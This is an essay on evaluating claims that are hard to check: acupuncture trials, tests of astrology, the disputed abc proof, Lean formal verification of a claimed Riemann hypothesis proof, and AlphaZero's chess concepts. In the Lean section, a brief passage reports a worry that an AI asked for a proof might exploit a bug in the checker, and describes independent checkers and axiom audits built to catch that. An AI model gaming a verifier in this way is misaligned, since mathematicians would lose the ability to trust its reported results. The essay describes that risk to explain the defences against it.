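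Researchers have become more open about this uncertainty. The protocol for a stroke trial, *Exploration of neuroimmune and brain network mechanisms of Jin's three-needle therapy*, states that its sham treatment is meant to control for attention and context, not to be physiologically inert. A reporting checklist now includes an item on why researchers chose their sham. For this item, *Acupuncture for amnestic mild cognitive impairment* says that the researchers based their sham on their previous trial, which explains little about the choice.

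Yajima and colleagues ran a trial that should better distinguish the three readings. The 75 participants had back pain and were treated with needles that pierced the skin, pressed on it or did not touch it. Neither the patients nor the acupuncturists knew which type was used. The researchers measured pain and whether the back muscles relaxed when the patient bent fully forward, which they often fail to do in people with back pain. Patients cannot easily change the muscle measurement by being hopeful or polite. The trial ended in March 2025, and the protocol they published in April 2026 contains no results.

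With only 25 people in each group, the trial could detect a large effect but would probably miss one of 0.2 standard deviations. A trial needs roughly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. If Yajima and colleagues find no difference, a small effect will therefore still be possible.

### Deciding whether to offer it

Doctors and health services have to decide whether to offer acupuncture before anyone settles the argument about sham acupuncture. In 2009, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended that doctors consider acupuncture for low back pain. NICE withdrew that advice in 2016 because there was not enough evidence that acupuncture worked better than a sham. It updated the guideline in July 2026, but the main changes that Guideline Central (2026) reports concern psychological therapy.

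Vickers and colleagues think this decision should rest on a comparison with no acupuncture rather than with a sham, because that is the choice patients face in practice, and no doctor offers them fake acupuncture. In their example, acupuncture halves pain for about one extra patient in five compared with no acupuncture, but for only one in 13 compared with a sham.

An American trial took the practical approach, to help Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, decide what to cover. *Acupuncture for Chronic Low Back Pain in Older Adults* (2025) reports on 800 patients with an average age of 74. All had usual medical care. One group also had 8 to 15 sessions of acupuncture, and another had those sessions plus four to six more to maintain the effect. After six months, disability had fallen by at least 30% in 39% of the first acupuncture group and 44% of the second, compared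 with 29% of the group with usual care alone. The average advantage over usual care was only 1.0 to 1.5 points on a 24-item disability questionnaire, but it lasted for a year, and serious harm was rare.

That trial had no sham group, so it can't show whether qi, the choice of points or even the needles matter. It shows that older patients offered acupuncture report somewhat less disability than those who are not. *Cost-effectiveness of recommended interventions for managing low back pain*, a review from October 2026, also compares treatments with usual care, and lists acupuncture among those that seem worth their cost.

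NICE's position also has some merit. Without a sham group, part of the measured benefit may come from patients who rate their pain as worse because they missed out on acupuncture. If the rest comes mostly from attention and expectation, a health service might be able to provide those more cheaply, and without an explanation that is probably false. Vickers and colleagues reply that other treatments do not easily reproduce this part of acupuncture's effect. The German trial supports this somewhat, since patients who had conventional care also saw doctors and physiotherapists, yet fewer of them improved.

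People with back pain feel better on average with acupuncture than without it, even if the reason has little to do with the acupuncture points. It would be a false dismissal to conclude from the theory's failure that the treatment doesn't help them. NICE did not quite make this mistake, because it asked whether acupuncture works better than a sham treatment, and the evidence that it does for back pain is weak.

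False endorsement is tempting because the theory covers far more than pain. Researchers are testing acupuncture for insomnia, recovery from stroke and memory problems, and they sometimes report good results. Wong (2026), in *In a randomized sham-controlled trial, acupoint thread embedding produced a between-group difference*, describes a trial in which practitioners placed threads under the skin at acupuncture points. After 24 weeks, overweight Chinese women who received the treatment had lost 3.0 kilograms more than those who received a sham. Such a trial would support the map of points only if the sham put the same threads in the wrong places. The pain trials are not evidence for these other uses, because only the theory links them to pain.

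## Astrology: a test set in the practitioners' own terms

Acupuncturists could complain that researchers had chosen a poor sham treatment. To avoid such complaints, several researchers let astrologers help design tests of astrology. The astrologers said what they could do and how often they expected to succeed, and then did about as well as guessing.

Astrologers work from a *birth chart*, a map of where the sun, moon and planets were when a person was born, as seen from the birthplace. It has twelve sectors called houses, each linked to an area of life such as money or health. Some astrologers, for example, take Mars in the third house as a clue to how a person communicates. Newspaper horoscopes use only the sun sign, which depends on the date of birth, and many astrologers have a low opinion of them.

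### Matching charts to people

A researcher can test whether astrologers can use "Mars in the third house" without understanding the phrase. In a *matching test*, the researcher might give an astrologer one birth chart and descriptions of three people, one of whom is the chart's owner. The astrologer picks the description that fits best. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time. If astrologers are right clearly more often, and nothing else gives the answer away, they can get information about people from charts, whether or not their explanation of how is correct.

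This is an outcome test, but it can include a hidden translation step. If the descriptions use a psychologist's categories, the astrologer has to convert the chart into those categories before choosing. An astrologer who could read character from a chart might do badly at the conversion.

An early matching test, published by Vernon Clark in 1961, seemed to favour astrology. Geoffrey Dean and Ivan Kelly, long-standing critics of astrology, point out in *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* (2003) that such tests typically used about ten charts, so luck could easily produce an impressive score.

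### Carlson's experiment

In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), Shawn Carlson, a young physicist in California, describes a test that he wanted both scientists and astrologers to accept. His advisers, from the National Council for Geocosmic Research, a group that astrologers respected, helped him word the claim, which was roughly that the positions of the planets at birth reveal a person's general character. They also listed about 90 well-regarded astrologers to invite. The astrologers insisted on birth times accurate to within 15 minutes, so Carlson asked for written records and did not accept a mother's memory.

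The advisers chose the California Personality Inventory (CPI) for the descriptions because they judged it the personality test closest to what astrologers can see in a chart. Its 480 true-or-false questions place a person on 18 scales, such as dominance and sociability. With each birth chart, the astrologers received the CPI profiles of three people, including the chart's owner. Neither they nor Carlson knew which profile was the owner's. The advisers predicted that astrologers would choose the right profile at least half the time.

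The astrologers returned choices for 116 charts, of which 40 (34%) were correct. Guessing would give about 39 correct choices, and the advisers had predicted at least 58. The astrologers also rated each profile's fit from 1 to 10, but first choices with high ratings were right no more often than those with low ratings. *Nature* published the study as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985).

In another part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick out the reading that an astrologer had written from their own chart, and succeeded 28 times out of 83, again 34%. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because the volunteers also had trouble recognising their own CPI profiles. They chose the right profile 45% of the time, but a comparison group, whose sets didn't include their own profiles, chose the one counted as right 42% of the time. McGrew and McFall, two psychologists at Indiana University,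 thought this might make the whole experiment inconclusive, because if people can't recognise themselves in a CPI profile, astrologers may not be able to recognise them there either.

### Ertel's recount

Suitbert Ertel of the University of Göttingen reanalyzed Carlson's data more than twenty years later. In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009), he argued that Carlson should have counted first and second choices together, as Carlson had planned to do before seeing the data.

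| Where astrologers ranked the right profile | Charts | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 39 |
| Second | 46 | 38 |
| Third | 28 | 38 |

The astrologers ranked the right profile first or second for 86 charts, compared with about 77 expected from guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Ertel also pooled all the ratings, which he read off Carlson's graphs, and found that the right profiles tended to be rated slightly higher. Chance would produce a link that strong about 4% of the time.

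Astrologers welcomed the recount. McRitchie (2010), in *Support for astrology from the 1985 Carlson double-blind study*, accused Carlson of using an unfairly skewed design and rejecting unexpected results. The astrologer Robert Currey announced new scientific support for astrology in *U-turn in Carlson's Astrology Test?* (2011). Ertel was more cautious and thought the data were too weak to verify astrology but strong enough to make Carlson's negative verdict untenable.

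The recount is weak evidence even for a small effect. Nearly all of the surplus comes from second choices, but astrologers who could read a chart should put the right profile first more often than second. Ertel treated the ratings as a replication, but they came from the same astrologers judging the same charts and profiles. Of the 19 profiles they rated 9 or 10, five were right, which is slightly worse than guessing.

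The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (perfect accuracy). *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology*, a page on an astrology website, complains that a review listed Carlson's result as 0.017 when Ertel had shown it to be 0.15. Both numbers fit the data, because first choices alone give (40 − 38.7) / (116 − 38.7), or 0.017, while Ertel's figure includes second choices.

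Ertel was right that a score near chance does not rule out a small ability. With 116 charts, the astrologers' true success rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 43%. Carlson went too far if he meant that the charts contain no information. But the 50% his advisers predicted is well above that range, and Ertel's recount does not make it plausible.

Some critics thought the test was unfair. The astrologer Teresa Hamilton, whom Carlson had credited with valuable suggestions, said he followed none of them. She also found that the three profiles for a chart were often quite similar. Others objected that the astrologers did not know each person's sex, which affects how to interpret a CPI profile. These problems could have lowered the score, although the advisers had reviewed the design before they made their prediction.

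### Giving astrologers the information they want

Researchers can deal with complaints about the CPI by asking astrologers what they would rather know, as McGrew and McFall did in 1990. Dean and Kelly report that six professional astrologers, selected by their peers, tried to match 23 people to their charts. For each person, the astrologers had two photographs, the results of two personality tests and answers to a 61-item questionnaire of their own. Each astrologer spent 12 to 24 hours matching. The best astrologer got three right, and so did a non-astrologer.

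*The Astrotest* (Nanninga, 1996) describes a Dutch version with a prize of 5,000 guilders. Forty-four astrologers tried to match seven charts with seven questionnaires, which Nanninga had compiled from questions they sent him. Of the 36 who estimated their score, half thought they had matched all seven. The 44 astrologers averaged 0.75 correct matches, compared with one expected from guessing, and half of them got none right. Of the 22 who answered a follow-up survey, 13 said they had not had enough information, although nearly all the participants had asked for less than they received.

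The website Clearer Thinking ran a larger test in 2024. Its earlier study of sun signs alone had found that they predicted nothing, and astrologers objected that this was not real astrology. In *We're launching a scientific test of astrology and anyone can participate*, the organisers agreed that the earlier study had not been fair to astrology as astrologers practise it. They recruited six astrologers to help design the new one.

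Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) describe the test in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* It had 12 multiple-choice questions, each about a real person. Participants read about 50 pieces of information about the person, including a brief life story, what their childhood home was like and how lucky they felt. The researchers based this information on what astrologers said they would want to ask someone whose chart they were trying to guess. Participants then chose the person's chart from five. The four decoys had the same birth year as the real chart, so participants couldn't use age to identify it, but all five charts had different sun and moon signs.

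The researchers counted 152 participants as astrologers because they had some experience and, after reading how the test worked, still expected to beat chance. Guessing would give an average of 2.4 right answers out of 12. The astrologers averaged 2.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.29 to 2.70. Nobody got more than five right, so nobody won the $1,000 prize for getting 11.

| Experience, in their own judgement | Astrologers | Thought they got right | Got right | Agreement between pairs |
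|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 52 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 22.2% |
| Experienced amateur | 47 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 23.3% |
| Between amateur and expert | 38 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 21.2% |
| Expert | 10 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 20.8% |
| World-class expert | 5 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 28.3% |
| *Guessing* | | | 2.4 | 20% |

The agreement figures also include a few people who had not expected to beat chance. More experienced astrologers were more confident but no more accurate.

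The astrology newsletter See By Starlight objects to tests that allow an hour or two for twelve trials, because many astrologers spend that long on a single chart. It also points out that different charts can resemble each other, so a wrong choice may be partly right. Haste and similar charts would make the task harder and might hide a small skill. But most of these astrologers thought they had done well after finishing, so they had not noticed that the task was too hard for them.

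The most encouraging result for astrology came from a later analysis of 17 participants whom the researchers could confirm were professionals. They averaged 3.29 right answers out of 12, or 27%, which 17 people would rarely achieve by guessing. However, researchers who divide their data in enough ways will usually find some group that did well, and the six professionals with the strongest credentials averaged only 2.83. All 17 answered questions about the same 12 people. On each of three questions, eight of the 17 chose the right chart. On the other nine, they gave about 32 right answers in total, and guessing would give about 31. Any group will look good on its best three questions, but the whole surplus could have come from a few of the 12 people happening to fit the stereotypes for their charts.

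Greenberg and Ferretti recommend a new test with only verified professionals and many more people to match. If the professionals again matched 27% of charts correctly, that would be a real discovery, though they would still be wrong about nearly three charts in four.

### When astrologers disagree

Researchers can also compare astrologers' answers with each other, which does not require knowing the right answer. Dean and Kelly liken this to checking that surveyors agree, which we can do whether they measure in feet or metres. The method is useful for any body of knowledge that outsiders cannot check independently.

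Disagreement limits how accurate a group can be. Two people who each get 10 out of 12 questions right miss at most four questions between them, so they must agree on at least eight. The five self-described world-class experts each thought they had got about 10 right, but on average two of them agreed on only 3.4. Someone who had never seen the correct charts could have told that the experts were badly overconfident.

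Dean and Kelly combined 25 studies of agreement among astrologers, covering nearly 500 astrologers. The average agreement was 0.10, where 1 is perfect, and psychologists generally want at least 0.8 from a test before they use it on individuals. The astrologers were looking at the same charts, so they differed over what the charts meant. Astrology and Science's *Overviews* lists a milder case in handwriting analysis, where analysts' agreement is 0.85 on features such as slant but 0.42 on what the writing shows about traits such as extraversion. If experts apply the same concepts to the same case and reach different conclusions, the concepts carry little stable information about that case.

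One gifted astrologer could still be right even if the others disagreed, so Greenberg and Ferretti also looked for high individual scores. Experts who agree may also share a mistake, as the writers who copied Gladwin's "Big Bird" did. In the 2024 test, the world-class experts agreed with each other the most but had the lowest average score, though there were only five of them, so that could be luck.

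An earlier study by Dean is better evidence that agreement is not enough. He asked 45 astrologers to judge from birth charts whether 120 people with extreme scores on a personality test were extraverted or introverted. On the one-third of judgements where the astrologers agreed most, their average agreement was 0.38, but their accuracy was 0.01, no better than a coin toss. Perhaps they agreed because they had learned some of the same wrong rules.

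The charts might still contain information that every astrologer misreads. Dean and Kelly tested this without astrologers. They took records of 2,101 people born in London in one week of March 1958 and put them in order of birth. On average, each person was born less than five minutes after the one before, so neighbours in the list had almost identical charts. Across 110 measures, including IQ, sociability and marital status, the average correlation between neighbours was −0.003. Identical twins from the same national survey had an average correlation of 0.58, so the measures could pick up real similarities.

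### What clients get from a reading

None of these tests measured whether a reading helps anyone, so poor scores on them are not evidence that readings don't help. Nanninga cites an argument by Dean and a colleague that scientists look for accuracy while astrologers look for satisfied clients. Some astrologers now treat the chart as a counselling tool and do not claim that it predicts behaviour. A client may value an hour of someone's attention, or find that the symbols prompt useful thoughts about a problem.

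But satisfied clients are also poor evidence that the chart is accurate. People readily recognise themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone. Dean and Kelly quote an astrologer who said some of the best readings had accidentally used the wrong chart. They also describe the psychologist Ray Hyman, who read palms for money as a teenager. His clients praised his accuracy just as highly when he told them the opposite of what their palms indicated.

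These are only anecdotes, but Dean and Kelly add that Dean found the same in 1987 when birth-chart readings reversed what the charts indicated. A researcher could also give some clients readings from someone else's chart, as a sham control, and compare how helpful the two groups found their readings. In ten studies that Dean and Kelly review, nearly 300 people tried to pick their own reading from several and did no better than chance. As Carlson warned, people may be bad at recognising accurate descriptions of themselves. If so, a client's feeling that a reading fits is not much use as evidence either. Someone who enjoys a reading has no reason to dismiss the experience, but relying on the chart to choose a business partner would be a false endorsement.

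## Proofs that few or no people understand: Mochizuki's theory and the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers could test astrologers' claims about people by observing people. Most mathematical theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no number of examples can establish them, and mathematicians rely on proofs instead. Normally, other experts read a proof and decide whether each step follows. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof in a vocabulary he had largely invented, and experts still disagree about whether it works. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI system produced a proof too long for anyone to read, and by the next day other mathematicians were sure it was correct.

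### The abc conjecture

When three whole numbers with no common factor satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, we can multiply together the different primes that divide any of them, using each prime once, and call the result *d*. Usually *d* is far larger than *c*. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so *d* is 330. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so *d* is 30, less than a quarter of *c*.

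The abc conjecture limits how often this can happen. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it as follows: for every ε above zero, only finitely many triples have *c* greater than *d*^(1 + ε). If ε is 0.4, the limit for *d* = 30 is 30^1.4, or about 117, so 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 164, so 128 is within it. Even if a computer searched for years without finding another exception, there could still be infinitely many larger ones.

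### A theory with its own vocabulary

Mochizuki's proof took up four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The papers relied on Hodge theaters, Frobenioids, prime strips and log-shells, most of which were new to readers. O'Neil argued that year that Mochizuki had not yet proved anything, because a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's job. Specialists held workshops on the theory in 2015 and 2016, but *easy as abc* (2022) reports that these did not lead to its acceptance.

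Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, illustrates the main idea with a simpler example, which takes two copies of the whole numbers and matches each number in the first with its square in the second. The matching preserves multiplication (2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36) but not addition (2 + 3 = 5, but 4 + 9 is not 25). Mochizuki wants to describe both copies in common terms, while allowing a little imprecision.

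Mathematicians can turn each abc triple into an *elliptic curve*, a kind of cubic equation, with a "height" that grows with *c*. IUT is meant to limit this height by showing that it is nearly the same as a multiple of itself. For example, if the height *h* and 6*h* differ by at most 10, then 5*h* is at most 10, so *h* is at most 2. A suitable limit of this kind for all the curves would prove the abc conjecture.

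### Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 the German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof. They located the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, the inequality from which the result is supposed to follow.

The arithmetic at that point is fairly simple. Write *Q* for the quantity that needs a limit and *R* for the quantity that should limit it. The corollary says that −*Q* is no larger than the average of several terms, and the number of terms depends on a prime chosen for the curve. In Mochizuki's version, the term numbered *j* is *jR* − *j*²*Q*. Scholze and Stix argued that his reasoning supports only *jR* − *Q*, without the *j*². If the prime is 5, there are two terms:

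| | With *j*² | Without *j*² |
|---|---|---|
| First term | *R* − *Q* | *R* − *Q* |
| Second term | 2*R* − 4*Q* | 2*R* − *Q* |
| Average | 1.5*R* − 2.5*Q* | 1.5*R* − *Q* |
| What follows if −*Q* is no larger than the average | *Q* is at most *R* | *R* is at least 0 |

The inequality limits *Q* only because of the *j*². Without it, *Q* cancels, leaving only the known fact that *R* is not negative. The real argument uses much larger primes and has error terms, but the same thing happens.

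The dispute about *j*² arises because the theory measures sizes in several copies of the same object, each with its own number line. Scholze and Stix argued that anyone who compares the measurements must first match up the number lines, and that the factors of *j*² disappear once this is done consistently. As a rough analogy, suppose two people measure the same rope and get 4 yards and 12 feet. If they ignore the units, they can wrongly conclude that 4 equals 12, but once they convert yards to feet, they learn only that their measurements agree.

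To get this far, Scholze and Stix had translated much of IUT into ordinary mathematics. They wrote, for instance, that choosing a Hodge theater amounts to choosing a copy of the original curve, and they treated identical copies as one object. They admitted that people might accuse them of removing the interesting part, but said that Mochizuki had failed to convince them during the week that the simplifications mattered.

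### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki thought the translation had destroyed his argument. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), he replied that Scholze and Stix had merged structures that the theory keeps apart, and had then found a contradiction in their own modified version. He said that his proof never matches up the number lines as they described. Instead, it places objects from both copies in a "common container", where a single measure of size applies to everything, with some loss of precision. Their report did not discuss this construction.

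Mochizuki is right that merging different things can ruin a valid argument. Both 2 and −2 have the square 4, but anyone who treats them as the same number can "prove" that 2 + 2 = 0. This example doesn't show whether the copies in IUT differ in a way that matters. An author can object to any unwelcome translation that it left out the essential part, and sometimes this will be true. Mochizuki wants critics to study the original papers in detail, which is a lot to ask of people who suspect that the papers contain a mistake. Kuhn similarly thought that people sometimes have to learn a vocabulary because they cannot translate it.

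Scholze and Stix did not prove that no argument of this kind could work, but a critic only needs to show that a step does not follow as written. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) agrees that Mochizuki failed to establish that there are several distinct structures to compare, which leaves the proof incomplete. But he says Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that such structures cannot exist.

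Mochizuki was chief editor of his own institute's journal, which published the papers in 2021. When two of his colleagues announced the acceptance, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objected in *Latest on abc* that major journals do not publish important proofs while experts publicly maintain that they are flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. In a later post, *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit wrote that most mathematicians had lost interest, apart from a small circle of supporters in Kyoto and Nottingham.

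The most useful recent evidence comes from people who have tried to stay neutral. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) describes a project in which researchers from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada are preparing IUT for checking by computer. They have worked on this at full scale since September 2024, in contact with Mochizuki. In July 2026 they were still suspending judgement, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of them could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They do not know whether the gap is in the proof or in their own understanding.

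So a second group, after much longer study, got stuck at the same step as Scholze and Stix. That makes a real gap more likely, and at the least, the papers' explanation of the step is inadequate. If the proof turns out to be right, most of the field will have made a false dismissal. But accepting it now because a journal published it would be a false endorsement.

### How a computer checks a proof

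Mathematicians had a problem with trust long before IUT, because nobody can personally check every result they use. They tend to rely instead on authors they know and journals they respect, as *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack balls, and were still only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to produce a *formal proof*, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof that has been checked, usually by a computer, all the way down to the basic rules of logic.

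The program that does this is called a *proof assistant*, and the one most mathematicians now use is Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define an even number as one that equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*, and then state the theorem. To prove it, they take two even numbers, *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and rearrange their sum as (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which fits the definition. Lean breaks the rearrangement into tiny steps and checks that each follows from a basic rule or from something already proved. If they wrote (*k* × *m*) + (*k* × *m*) by mistake, Lean would reject the proof.

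A small part of Lean called the *kernel* does the final checking. It checks every proof the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote it and whether or not the author understood it. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the *axioms* (the basic assumptions), the definitions used in the statement, and the statement itself.

This largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar vocabulary. Stating the abc conjecture requires only familiar ideas such as primes and powers. If someone completed a Lean proof of it using IUT, a reader would not need to know what a Hodge theater is. A badly chosen intermediate definition might make the proof fail, but it could not make Lean accept a false conclusion about whole numbers.

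No one has completed such a proof. Mochizuki reported in April 2026 that his group had written "skeletal" Lean code for the last part of the step to Corollary 3.12, but that it was not yet ready for release. He divides the task into five stages and says the group is early in the first. He considers the logic simple, so he sees Lean more as a way to communicate it than as a way to check it. He says that people will not study the theory until they are confident it is right, but that they cannot become confident without studying it.

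Partial code would not give outsiders that confidence. It would show that one statement in the language of IUT follows from another, so readers would still have to understand the language and check that the disputed claim was not among the assumptions.

The kernel itself could contain mistakes, and mathematicians found several in 2026, after AI models became good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, although Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen one do so without being asked. He explains that people therefore run important proofs through several separately written checkers, hoping that they do not share the same bug. He went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, which he finished just before it was needed.

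### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the *zeta function*, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

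The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error there is at most about 550, and it gives a similar limit for every larger number. Before the proof, people had checked trillions of zeros by computer and found them all on the line, but a later zero could still have been off it.

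Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note, rather than as an ordinary paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (Garud, 2026) reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself did not yet fully understand it. Reading it at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about 14 years.

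The computers were much quicker. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, and experts review what goes into it. The communities had checked four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code runs through Lean without errors, as dozens of people had confirmed.
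- The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
- Several independent checkers, including con-leche, accept the proof.

They ran the checkers on an exported copy containing only the raw proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed. He also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof of it. Rubinstein used Claude, which had helped find the proof, to help run the checks. But he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat them, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT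 was among those who checked the proof separately.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same theorems, including a more general hypothesis about relatives of the zeta function. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it.

### Proving the wrong statement

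Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

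That mistake is fairly harmless. It makes the statement false, so nobody will be able to prove it, and the author will eventually find out why. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Compare two ways of writing it:

- For every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* and *q* are prime **and** *p* + *q* = *n*.
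- For every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that **if** *p* and *q* are prime, **then** *p* + *q* = *n*.

The second version is trivial to prove, because we can choose 1 for both *p* and *q*, whatever *n* is. Since 1 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic that makes the whole "if … then" sentence true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would think a computer had verified Goldbach's conjecture.

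The Riemann proof was well protected against this kind of error. Mathematicians had already put the statement in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. The same project had used its definitions to prove a classic theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if they were badly wrong. The statement is also short: if the zeta function is zero at a point *s* other than 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there.

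Other statements take much longer to check. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to the post, the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is good evidence against some errors, such as leaving a group off the list, which would have made the theorem false. But if the definitions had made one of the families on the list too broad, the proof might still have worked.

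OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume so. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly to save time could cause lasting damage.

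### Correct but not yet understood

People can use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime. He could guarantee the right answer only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Now that the generalized hypothesis is proved, the guarantee holds, and people can use the test without reading the Lean proof.

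Mathematicians also want to know which ideas made the proof work after more than 160 years of failure, and whether those ideas would solve other problems. Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of several AI models, and the draft of 22 November has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions in the language of ordinary number theory, but does not yet prove any of them. The draft is a start on an explanation, though it would be badly incomplete as an independent proof. Its gaps do not cast doubt on the hypothesis, because the Lean proof does not depend on the guide.

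The shorter version should help too, though 76,000 lines of code can still be very hard to follow. Whoever explains the proof may have to invent new concepts, or learn to recognise ones that Claude used without naming them. Checking the proof in Lean will not necessarily expose a wrong explanation, because a person can misdescribe why a correct proof works, just as Gladwin misdescribed what navigators called a star they steered by successfully.

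### Why most claims have no such checker

Formal checking works for claims "expressed in precise mathematical terms", according to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*. These can include claims that a piece of software or hardware meets its specification, but engineers first have to describe the system mathematically.

The claims about navigation, whales and medicine in earlier sections do not follow from axioms. To prove that qinghao cures malaria, someone would have to define "qinghao", a name used for at least six plants, and "cure", because whether a patient counts as cured can depend on whether they are checked after a week or a month. Even with perfect definitions, they would need facts about what happens in patients' bodies. A proof assistant can check a calculation based on a trial's results, but not whether a nurse wrote down the right parasite count.

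It is also harder to make a formal statement match its intended meaning when the claim is about the world. Suppose engineers prove that the software in an insulin pump never orders more than ten units an hour. Lean can fully check that proof, but not whether the motor delivers the amount the software orders, or whether ten units an hour is safe for the person wearing the pump.

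## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Anyone can see whether a chess program wins its games, though the program usually can't prove that a move is best. Programs have played better than any human for many years, so players have good reason to take a program's move seriously even when they don't understand it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached that level by playing against itself, without training on human games, so it might use ideas that people have missed. Researchers tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four world chess champions.

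AlphaZero's concepts partly overlap with those of human players. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper layers. They say the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". That may be right, but the network could also be storing familiar concepts in a form that their method reads badly.

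### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, with a search that uses these estimates to explore possible lines of play. The numbers the network computes for a position are called *activations*. One of the layers the researchers studied has 16,384 of them.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search, and looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step.

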